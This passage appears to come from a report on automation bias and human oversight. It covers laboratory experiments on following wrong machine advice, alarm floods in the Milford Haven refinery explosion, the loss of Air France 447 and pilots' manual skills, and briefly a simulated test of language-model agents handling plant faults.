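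Someone who opened three out of four would score 0.75. This partly answers Moray's objection. The researchers had also told participants to check every diagnosis, so those who skipped checks were ignoring an instruction, even if skipping them was a sensible use of time.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, and 14 worked without one. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students accepted it, whereas 13 of the 14 without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to check the diagnosis. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace, apparently opening the readings as a routine.

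Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), tested this explanation on 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and three of these said that nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway, and he could not clearly say why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall what they had checked.

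*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 23 students used an earlier version of the simulation. Most of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the checks.

| Experiment | Students with an aid | Accepted the wrong diagnosis | After an incomplete check | After a complete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 17 | about 14 | about 3 |
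| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 88 | 11 | 6 | 5 |

The share of students who accepted the wrong diagnosis ranges from 13% to 74%, so no single figure describes how often people follow bad advice. Skitka's explanation accounts for somewhat more than half of the errors, and nearly all the rest came after complete checks. Reichenbach and colleagues' interviews suggest that in most of those cases, people looked at the information without taking it in.

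Operators may deliberately discount contradictory evidence more often outside the laboratory. The spacecraft's readings always clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and no student had reason to think a gauge was broken. Nuclear operators are used to faulty instruments and are often right to disregard an odd reading. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer wrongly explained away a missing buoy.

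Operators can also discount physical cues. In a 2001 simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, an aid told pilots whether ice was building up on the wings or the tail. Compared with having no aid, pilots made more correct decisions when it was right and fewer when it was wrong. Most of their errors with the wrong aid came from following it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The aid's mistakes did more harm when it also recommended what to do.

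### Accountability, reminders and a second person

Mosier and colleagues tested whether holding their pilots accountable would make them less likely to follow bad advice, as it should if people follow it because they don't feel responsible for the outcome. They found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable. The experiment gives airlines no reason to expect that telling careless pilots they have a new responsibility will make them more careful.

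Skitka tested several other remedies on 144 students, using the same flying task and an aid that again gave six wrong instructions. She told some students they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told others they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

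The on-screen reminder made no difference. Students who were free to check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. The group that had learned about the errors followed 2.59, a third fewer than the first group, but the briefing did not reduce omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Nothing eliminated the bias, but Skitka's briefing did reduce the number of wrong instructions that students followed.

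In the same experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the display and did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and single students in either kind of error. Students followed about 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people each missed that many and checked independently, both would miss only 0.54 × 0.54, or 29%, and a pair would follow about 1.8 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 single students, a drop that large would almost certainly have been visible.

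The students in each pair were evidently not checking independently. Both could see the gauges and the aid's message, but each could assume that the other was checking the message. Skitka cites earlier work in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes as people alone. Doing the multiplication may also have kept the co-pilots from looking up, whereas the third pilot on Lion Air flight JT043 was free to watch.

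Students in a laboratory lack an airline crew's years of training in cross-checking each other. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center tested pairs of pilots, who made such errors too. No pilots in the study flew alone, so it cannot show whether having a second pilot prevented any errors.

### Letting people see the aid fail

In one of the Berlin experiments, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether seeing the aid fail makes a difference to people who already know it can be wrong. They trained 24 people on the spacecraft simulation and warned all of them that the aid might fail. During training, the aid worked perfectly for one group and occasionally gave the other a false diagnosis. In the test that followed, the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers used the checking score to measure how thoroughly each person verified its diagnoses.

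The people who had seen failures in training opened significantly more of the readings they needed, but they still did not check every reading every time. Five people, about 21% of all participants, accepted the wrong diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. Five errors are too few to estimate reliably how many the training prevented, so the experiment is better evidence that training improved checking than that it improved decisions.

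In an experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, an automated aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 who had already seen it fail accepted the diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only 11 errors, so the true benefit of seeing the aid fail early could be much smaller or larger.

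The early failure also had a lasting effect on checking. Among students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who had seen it fail opened 97.4% of the needed readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking as thoroughly as before, so their stated trust was a poor guide to how carefully they checked.

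Seeing an aid fail in one way does not prepare people for it to fail in another. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues with 23 students, one group saw the aid miss two of ten faults in training, while the other only heard that it could fail. All the diagnoses it gave in training were correct. In the later test, the aid missed two faults and, at the end, gave one false diagnosis. At the first missed fault, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures made an omission error, compared with 18% of those who had seen them. But about three-quarters of the students accepted the false diagnosis, in nearly equal numbers from both groups.

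In an earlier account, apparently of the experiment with 24 people, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper reported that those who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to learn that a particular function is unreliable without concluding that the whole machine is. Training that uses planted failures would therefore have to include every important kind.

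The training may only teach people earlier what they would soon learn at work. At the second missed fault, the group without failure training made omission errors 22% of the time, close to the trained group's 18%. The training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be a disaster.

These results come from small groups of students, most of them at one institute, and newer publications have not settled how far they apply elsewhere. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which studies pathologists' use of computer advice, describes the evidence on what strengthens or weakens automation bias, including time pressure, as inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Neither publication replicates the Berlin training experiments.

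### When approval is only a formality

None of these groups quite fits the definition of rubber-stamping, though Skitka's students came much closer than those in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. Skitka's students responded as the aid advised on about 94% of the events where it was right, and they followed 65% of its wrong instructions. In Manzey's experiment, students with an aid diagnosed nearly all the ordinary faults correctly, so they hardly ever overturned good advice, and 43% of them accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis.

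A supervisor cannot easily tell from the approval rate alone whether an operator is accepting wrong advice. If an aid is wrong once in 19 diagnoses, as in the Berlin experiment, an operator who rejects only the wrong ones has an approval rate of about 95%, which is hard to distinguish over a few dozen decisions from the 100% of someone who approves everything. The record of what a person opened is not much more useful, since more than half of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in that experiment had a perfect checking record. The most direct test is to plant some wrong advice and count how much of it people reject, which also lets them see the aid fail.

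A second signature has the same weakness if both people start from the machine's recommendation, because its value depends on the two people making different errors. Having someone decide before seeing the advice can help with this. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that it reduces over-reliance, though it also takes up some of the time the aid was supposed to save.

Making checks easier should also help. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when checking a diagnosis required only two readings. For the hardest faults, which also required them to operate the system and watch how it responded, they completed 91.1%. Students whose aid would carry out the whole repair once they approved it skipped the most steps. They usually opened the readings but left out the actions that could have proved the diagnosis wrong.

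## The Milford Haven refinery explosion: alarms that hid the fault

The students in the Berlin experiments dealt with one alarm at a time and could get the readings they needed with a few clicks. On 24 July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in south-west Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. The fault that led to the explosion had begun hours earlier: a valve was shut, but the control system showed it as open.

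### A morning with a closed valve

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its full investigation report in 1997. The report begins with a thunderstorm that Sunday morning. Lightning started a fire in the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut the unit down. The storm also disrupted the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Staff shut down the units around the cracker during the morning but kept the cracker running.

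One of the cracker's columns, the *debutaniser*, separates butane from petrol. When the storm interrupted the flow, the liquid level in this column fell, and its outlet valve closed to stop it from emptying. When the flow returned, the control system showed that the valve had reopened, but it was still shut. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave.

The pressure rose until relief valves released material towards the flare, the tall stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. On the way, the material passed through a drum that catches liquid. The refinery had earlier changed the drum's pumps, so they could no longer remove a large volume quickly. The drum overfilled, and at about 1.23 p.m., some five hours after the storm, liquid surged into its corroded outlet pipe and broke it. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud ignited about 110 metres away. The explosion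 injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

HSE's short case summary *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the false valve reading alongside poor maintenance and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also criticizes the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators knew for hours that something was wrong. Even without knowing the cause, they could have stopped the column from filling by cutting off the feed. Shutting down a cracker is expensive and has its own risks, which probably made it tempting to keep looking for the fault instead.

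### What a mass balance or a walk would have shown

Liquid builds up in a vessel at a rate equal to the flow in minus the flow out. Suppose 60 tonnes an hour were entering the column. With the outlet shut, it would have gained a tonne a minute. An operator who saw "60 in, 0 out" on one screen would have known that the column was filling, without first having to suspect that the valve indicator was wrong. The flow meters would not have needed to be very accurate, because the difference between the flow in and the flow out was the entire flow in.

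HSE found that the control panel graphics did not give the operators the overview of the process they needed. Each screen covered part of the plant, so the operators had to compare screens while the alarms kept coming. The full report recommended displays that summarize the balance of mass or volume across the process.

Someone sent to the valve could probably have checked within minutes whether its real position matched the screen, because control valves usually have a stem that moves as they open and close. But a refinery has a great many valves, and this one looked normal from the control room. In the Brazilian nuclear plant, a field operator found the leaking tank because he happened to walk past it. With a mass balance, the operators at Milford Haven would have known which valve to send someone to.

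### 2.4 seconds for each alarm

The 275 alarms in eleven minutes averaged one every 2.4 seconds. If the two operators had divided them evenly, each would have had 4.8 seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act on it. Nobody can diagnose a fault at that pace, and the most an operator can do is silence the alarms.

The refinery had marked 87% of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, including many that were only for information, so the priorities did little to help operators pick out the urgent ones. The alarm for a high level in the flare drum, which by then mattered more than almost any other, was easy to miss among the rest.

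### Why people stop answering alarms

Most of those alarms were probably true, in the sense that some reading really had crossed its limit. Plants also have false alarms, and even an accurate detector produces a lot of them when the hazard is rare. Take a hazard that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm that catches 99% of hazards and sounds falsely in 5% of safe checks. Over 100,000 checks the results are:

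| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard present | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No hazard | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,094 | 94,906 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are real, or about 2%. Even if the detector caught every hazard, the share would still be about 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Independent evidence is a cheaper remedy. If a second sensor with the same error rates but unrelated errors also sounds, the chance of a real hazard rises from 2% to about 28%.

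People notice how often an alarm is true and adjust how often they respond. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true. Most of the others answered either all of them or none.

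This habit would be disastrous with the alarm in the table. Someone who answered a random 2% of alarms would respond to about two of the 100 hazards, so *d* in the earlier arithmetic would be about 0.02 even with a detector that catches 99% of hazards. If time were no constraint, answering every alarm would be worthwhile when a missed hazard is more than about 50 times as bad as a wasted response, and at a refinery it can easily be thousands of times as bad. But each wasted response leaves an operator less time to respond to other alarms.

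Experienced people with other information don't always behave like this. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings that aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, and centres with more false warnings had more warnings that nobody acted on. But they found no sign that controllers there ignored true warnings or responded to them late. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic for themselves, so they did not have to judge an alert only by how reliable earlier ones had been, whereas the Milford Haven operators had no comparable view of the column.

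### What the alarm standards ask for

The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), an industry body, first published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999, five years after the explosion. EEMUA describes it as the globally accepted guide. A fourth edition, with new material on remote sites, came out in December 2024, according to Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation issued its own standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, which became the basis for the international standard IEC 62682.

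These documents give plants numbers to measure themselves against. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* lists typical targets, which Chemical Engineering says are based on the three publications, with many copied directly. The action limit is the point at which a plant should do something about its alarms.

| Measure, for one operator | Target | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | under 288 | over 432 |
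| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 to 2 | over 3 |
| Most alarms in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | over 10 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | over 5% |

A rate of 288 alarms a day is one every five minutes. The safety consultancy exida gives ten or more alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood. The Milford Haven operators were receiving alarms at a rate of 250 in ten minutes. If they shared them equally, each had 125, more than 12 times that threshold.

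The simplest remedy is to delete alarms. According to Control Engineering's *Implementing Alarm Management per the ANSI/ISA-18.2 Standard*, ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as signalling a malfunction, deviation or "abnormal condition requiring a response". A message that requires nothing of the operator belongs in a log. Engineers therefore go through a plant's alarms one at a time, asking what the operator should do about each, how soon, and what will happen if they don't. They also use the answers to set each alarm's priority. A common rule of thumb is to make about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low.

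Some alarms are useful only in certain conditions. A low-flow alarm on a pump, for example, becomes a nuisance once somebody has switched the pump off. *State-based alarming* turns such alarms on and off as the plant changes state, which would have spared the Brazilian operators many of the unnecessary alarms during their shutdown. It also gives an official, recorded form to what nuclear operators did informally when they moved alarm limits for their own use.

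Most of the targets are averages, so they can miss a rare emergency. The target of one per cent of time in flood allows 7.2 hours in a 30-day month, which is longer than the whole morning at Milford Haven. A plant could therefore have a five-hour flood every month and still meet it. That plant would fail the limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes, so that limit is the figure to use when judging whether an operator could cope with a real upset.

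There is little evidence on whether plants meet the targets, and what there is looks bad. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* states that rates of thousands of alarms a day are common in the chemical industries, but this is a general remark not based on a survey. Hills, in a student report at the University of Southern Queensland, compared alarm records from two companies with the standards and found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the limit. Against a limit of 5%, that would be more than a quarter of all alarms, though two companies cannot represent an industry. The problem has also persisted since 1994. exida reports that the US Chemical Safety Board named the lack of alarm review and of state-based alarming among the factors contributing to a gas well blowout that killed five workers in Oklahoma in January 2018.

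### Testing the remedies in a flood

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested some of these remedies on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, and analysed results from 87. One group had paper procedures and no special help. A second had paper procedures and prioritized alarms. A third had prioritized alarms and on-screen procedures. A fourth had both of these and an AI aid that identified the fault early, described its likely consequences and listed the steps to take.

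Each participant faced three faults. In the hardest, which caused an alarm flood, cooling failed and the reactor began to overheat. Nobody could repair the cooling from the control room. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator was assumed to have fixed the cooling.

Prioritizing alarms significantly reduced failures in the flood, although the number of alarms was about the same with and without it. People seem to have benefited from knowing which alarms to deal with first. The results for the other aids are much less clear. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the data, and the models give different estimates of the chance of success in the flood:

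| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prioritized alarms | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Also on-screen procedures | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Also the AI aid | 0.31 | 0.45 |

In the first model, the AI group did worse than the group with prioritized alarms and paper procedures, but in the second it did best. In direct comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference in failures when they added on-screen procedures or the AI aid. People with the aid did recover faster from the two easier faults. The aid showed no clear benefit in the flood, but with about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

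The main aim was to predict from a person's behaviour whether they would respond correctly, so that a control room could offer help in time. The better model was right 89.5% of the time. Always predicting success would have given the right answer about 72% of the time, so the model's advantage was only about 17 percentage points. The strongest predictor was the number of alarms, but this is partly a result of failing, because an operator who lets a fault grow sets off more alarms. The speed of a person's first reaction did not improve the predictions at all.

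Such a predictor is itself an alarm, and the share of its warnings that are false depends on how often operators fail. It caught 78% of failures and wrongly predicted failure in about 6% of successful runs. Those rates are tolerable when 28% of runs fail, as they did here. If operators in a real plant failed once in 100 responses, only about 12% of its warnings would be right.

### AI agents in the operator's chair

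Some researchers want software to choose the response as well. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had language models handle faults in a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The models could change the targets of the automatic controllers, cut production, start a spare pump, or request emergency cooling or venting. They could not bypass the *interlocks*, independent automatic functions that activate when a reading reaches a dangerous limit.

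Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. In the runs that compared four small language models, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B each cut this to seven even with no check on their proposals, and to between five and eight with one. Checking made a much bigger difference for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops unchecked. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure reduced these to seven, but asking the model to judge its own proposals raised them to 15. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

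Agents did best with failed pumps, where the remedy was to start the spare. They did worse when the obvious response to one reading harmed something else. In one scenario a drum was leaking, and an agent lowered its target level without testing the change first. The controller then drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 if the agent had done nothing. Another agent, whose proposals were first tested on a copy of the simulation, cut production instead and kept liquid in the drum until the leak ended. The first agent's mistake resembles the one at Three Mile Island, where operators also acted on a level without knowing where the liquid was going.

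In four scenarios the condenser lost most of its cooling, and no single action the researchers evaluated could keep the plant within its limits. The best available policy was to hand the problem to a person. In the other scenarios, the simulation did the work people would have done. Each fault disappeared on a schedule, as though someone had repaired it, and a simulated shift operator then reset the interlocks. A successful agent gained time for a repair, as the participants in the formaldehyde experiment also had to do.

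The simulation paused the plant while the agents generated their decisions, which made their task easier. With Mistral 7B and the trial simulation, a decision took 405 seconds on average. The fastest fault stopped the plant about 414 seconds after it began, and the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm a similar fault. In real time, this agent would therefore have been too late. GPT-5 nano with the fixed rules took 28 seconds. No human operators were tested on the same scenarios, so the results cannot show whether an agent would do better than a person.

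The scoring also rewards keeping the plant running. Each stop costs a notional $20,000, and these charges make up about 90% of the money an agent could save. But stopping is often right, and the staff at Milford Haven carried on for too long. An agent selected for making few stops might do the same, though here the interlocks limited the harm it could do.

One of the 20 scenarios is close to what happened at Milford Haven. A valve on the reactor's outlet can pass only a fifth of its normal maximum flow, even when the controller signals it to open fully, and the reactor fills. With no agent or operator, an interlock cuts off the feed when the level gets too high, and the plant does not have to stop. The interlock uses the true level in the simulation, so a false reading cannot affect it. A real plant would need a separate, well-maintained level sensor to come close to that. HSE's full report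 similarly recommended that the ultimate safety of a refinery should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm.

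## Air France 447 and the loss of hand-flying skill

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after its autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. During that time, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, names the crash as a prominent example of poor hand-flying. The 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, BEA, also found that the pilots flew badly, but it gives several reasons, most of them other than loss of skill.

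### From the autopilot to the sea

An airliner measures its speed with *pitot probes*, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet, at night in light turbulence, when ice crystals most likely blocked all three of its probes. The captain had just left for a rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, and the other had 4,479.

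The autopilot disconnected at 2.10 a.m. because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The flight computers also switched to a mode without their usual stall protection. The aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying responded with large sideways movements of his sidestick while also pulling the nose up. Within about ten seconds the nose was 11° above the horizon. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed.

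BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. So for the first minute, the pilots only had to keep the wings level and make no pitch inputs.

The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. He read out messages from the warning screen, noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection. The correct response is to lower the nose, but the pilot flying applied full thrust and raised it further. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

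About a minute after the fault began, all three speed displays agreed again. The captain returned to the cockpit half a minute later. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40°, and just then the stall warning stopped.

The stall warning stopped because the computers discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the warning cannot work without those readings. The stall was so deep that the measured speed had fallen below this limit. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice he then pulled the nose up again, and the warning stopped. Anyone judging by the sound would have thought that lowering the nose, which was the correct action, caused the stall and that raising it ended the stall. BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by this stage.

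The pilots detected the loss of airspeed readings almost at once. They never diagnosed the stall, although the engines and flight controls worked normally until impact.

### Thirteen crews who kept control

BEA also studied 13 earlier flights on which an A330 or A340 had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. All 13 crews kept control, and apart from five deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. These flights show that ordinary crews could manage this failure, but they can't be used to estimate how often crews would crash, because BEA knew of other cases and could study only those with enough data.

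Under Airbus's procedure for unreliable airspeed, pilots are supposed to switch off the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust, but BEA found no sign that any of the 13 crews had done this. The stall warning sounded on nine of the flights. BEA compared the accounts of crews who had experienced such airspeed failures and found that many had thought the warning made no sense.

Air France pilots reported nine losses of airspeed readings between May 2008 and March 2009. Because no aircraft had strayed far from its flight path, Air France, Airbus and the regulators assumed that having a procedure was enough protection, and nobody noticed that pilots were not following it. Air France had decided to replace its airspeed probes, and the first new ones arrived six days before the crash.

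### What the crew lacked

Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator a few months earlier, but in that exercise the failure came just after take-off and set off no alarms. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. At cruising height an aircraft flies much closer to the angle that triggers the stall warning, so a modest pull on the stick can set it off. BEA thought that the pilot flying may have been aiming for 12.5° nose-up, a figure he had memorized for a stall warning at take-off.

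"Loss of skill" is therefore a misleading description of this part of the accident. Airline pilots did not fly by hand at that height in normal service, so the copilots had never had much of this skill to lose. Flying more landings by hand might have made them more confident but would not have taught them how an A330 handles at 35,000 feet.

The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but the cockpit screen showed the pilots only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Nothing on the displays specifically showed an approaching stall, and the A330 had no angle-of-attack gauge. The *flight director*, a pair of bars that shows a pilot where to point the nose, kept disappearing and reappearing. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The pilot may have followed them, as people in the experiments on automation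 bias followed wrong advice, but BEA could not establish this.

The pilots also had no shared understanding of what was happening. The copilot who was flying never said what he was trying to do, and neither copilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick. Before leaving the cockpit, the captain had implied that the less experienced copilot was his deputy, but he had not said so clearly in front of both men, and the other copilot soon took the lead. At one point the more experienced copilot took control without saying so, and his colleague took it back almost immediately. When the captain returned, they told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, which gave him little useful information.

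Surprise made all of this harder. The pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and another alert sounded for 34 of them. BEA regarded surprise as a normal reaction for any crew. It is enough to explain the first pull on the sidestick, but it explains less well why the pilot kept pulling. BEA offered several possible reasons, including a fear of flying too fast and an earlier wish to climb above the cloud, but did not choose between them.

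### Which skills fade

One accident cannot test Bainbridge's prediction of skill loss, but an experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, published in 1971, came closer. They trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees still scanned the instruments and handled the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

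Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether long use of automation has the same effect on pilots who fly regularly. They tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, and all had learned to fly without automation. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes for practice, but only two also switched off the flight director.

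These pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they flew an arrival with neither aid, they left the assigned course in only one of 48 cases. They held speed less well, straying by more than 10 knots in 14 of 64 cases when they flew a missed approach (an abandoned landing) by hand.

The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts instead of the flight computer. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the first beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

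Casner and colleagues also gave each pilot three instruments with false readings, after switching off the messages that would normally announce such a fault. A second pilot, working with the researchers, carried out routine tasks but offered no advice.

| False instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
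| Own heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Every airspeed display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all of the 16 pilots detected the airspeed fault, which resembled the one on flight 447, but many did not look at a working instrument on the other side of the cockpit. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first stall warning, as the Air France pilot should have done, though only five added thrust. Eight pilots had at most two stall warnings, while the other eight had between four and 13 each before they resolved the problem.

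Well-learned hand-eye skills seem to fade slowly, while the mental skills needed to fly without automation seem to fade faster. The 1971 experiment is better evidence of fading because it tested people before and after a break. Casner and colleagues tested their pilots only once, so the difficulty of the tasks, rather than forgotten skills, may explain some of the errors. Disuse is still a plausible cause, because none of the 16 pilots practised the old form of navigation.

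The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). They may have lost skill because they had stopped following what the automation did, but pilots whose minds wander easily might have done worse anyway. Pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in training did no better than the rest.

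### Recent practice and precision

Other researchers have found a greater decline in pilots' handling skills. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an American airline licence. The pilots had also overrated their own skills.

Haslbeck and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline scheduled almost all of them for the test, which limited the bias toward confident volunteers. Late in a simulated night flight, the autopilot and flight director failed, and each pilot had to follow the runway's radio beams down by hand.

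Seven captains and two first officers strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's licence, a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small. But the captains' typical deviations from both beams were also more than twice as large as the first officers', which chance is very unlikely to explain. The captains had over four times as many flying hours, so total experience had not prevented their larger deviations.

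The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, the A340 instead of the A320. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly addressed this problem by testing 126 captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted precision best, with long-haul pilots flying less precisely. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson had similarly found in 2009 that flying in the weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours. None of these researchers assigned pilots to fly more or less, so something else about long-haul work, such as the aircraft itself, could account for part of the difference.

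These results are compatible with those from the 747 simulator because Casner and colleagues used a looser standard than the licence limit, counting a deviation from the beam only when the needle reached the end of its scale. A pilot can lose precision through lack of practice and still make few errors large enough to count in their study.

### Rules, airline policies and surprise training

BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require regular practice in hand-flying near a stall, including at high altitude. It also asked for simulator sessions to include surprises, because pilots usually know which failures to expect. For the aircraft itself, it recommended changes such as a clear message when the computers detect unreliable speeds and a stall warning that keeps working when the measured speed is very low.

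Air France replaced its remaining old probes within ten days of the crash. That summer it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session that included high-altitude flying and approaches to a stall. In the United States, the FAA encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since 2019 it has required airline pilots to practise handling unreliable airspeed and full stalls in a simulator.

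Some pilots avoid flying by hand on normal flights, even when they are allowed to, because they fear setting off alerts in the systems that airlines use to monitor flight data, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). Most pilots in the survey thought that simulator training alone was not enough. At one large airline, recorded data showed that 30% of pilots moved the rudder back and forth too much after the autopilot disconnected on approach. Airlines could encourage practice by letting pilots declare a hand-flown approach in advance, so that nobody treats a small deviation as misconduct.

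Trainers are still working out how to prepare pilots for surprise. Halldale's *The Missing Pillar* reports a November 2026 talk by Cristian Mandu, an Etihad captain who is completing a PhD on the subject. He has observed that pilots in a simulator recover much faster from surprise when they have a *memory item*, a short sequence of actions they know by heart. Most failures have no memory item, so he proposes one general sequence for all of them.

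This is plausible, but Air France 447 shows two ways it could fail. The unreliable-airspeed procedure already had memory items, and neither this crew nor the 13 others used them. And if BEA was right about the 12.5° figure, the pilot did remember something he had practised, but for a different phase of flight. A general sequence would have to be safe at any height and speed. To test one, researchers would need to surprise pilots trained in it with failures they had never practised, and compare them with pilots who had spent the same time on ordinary training.

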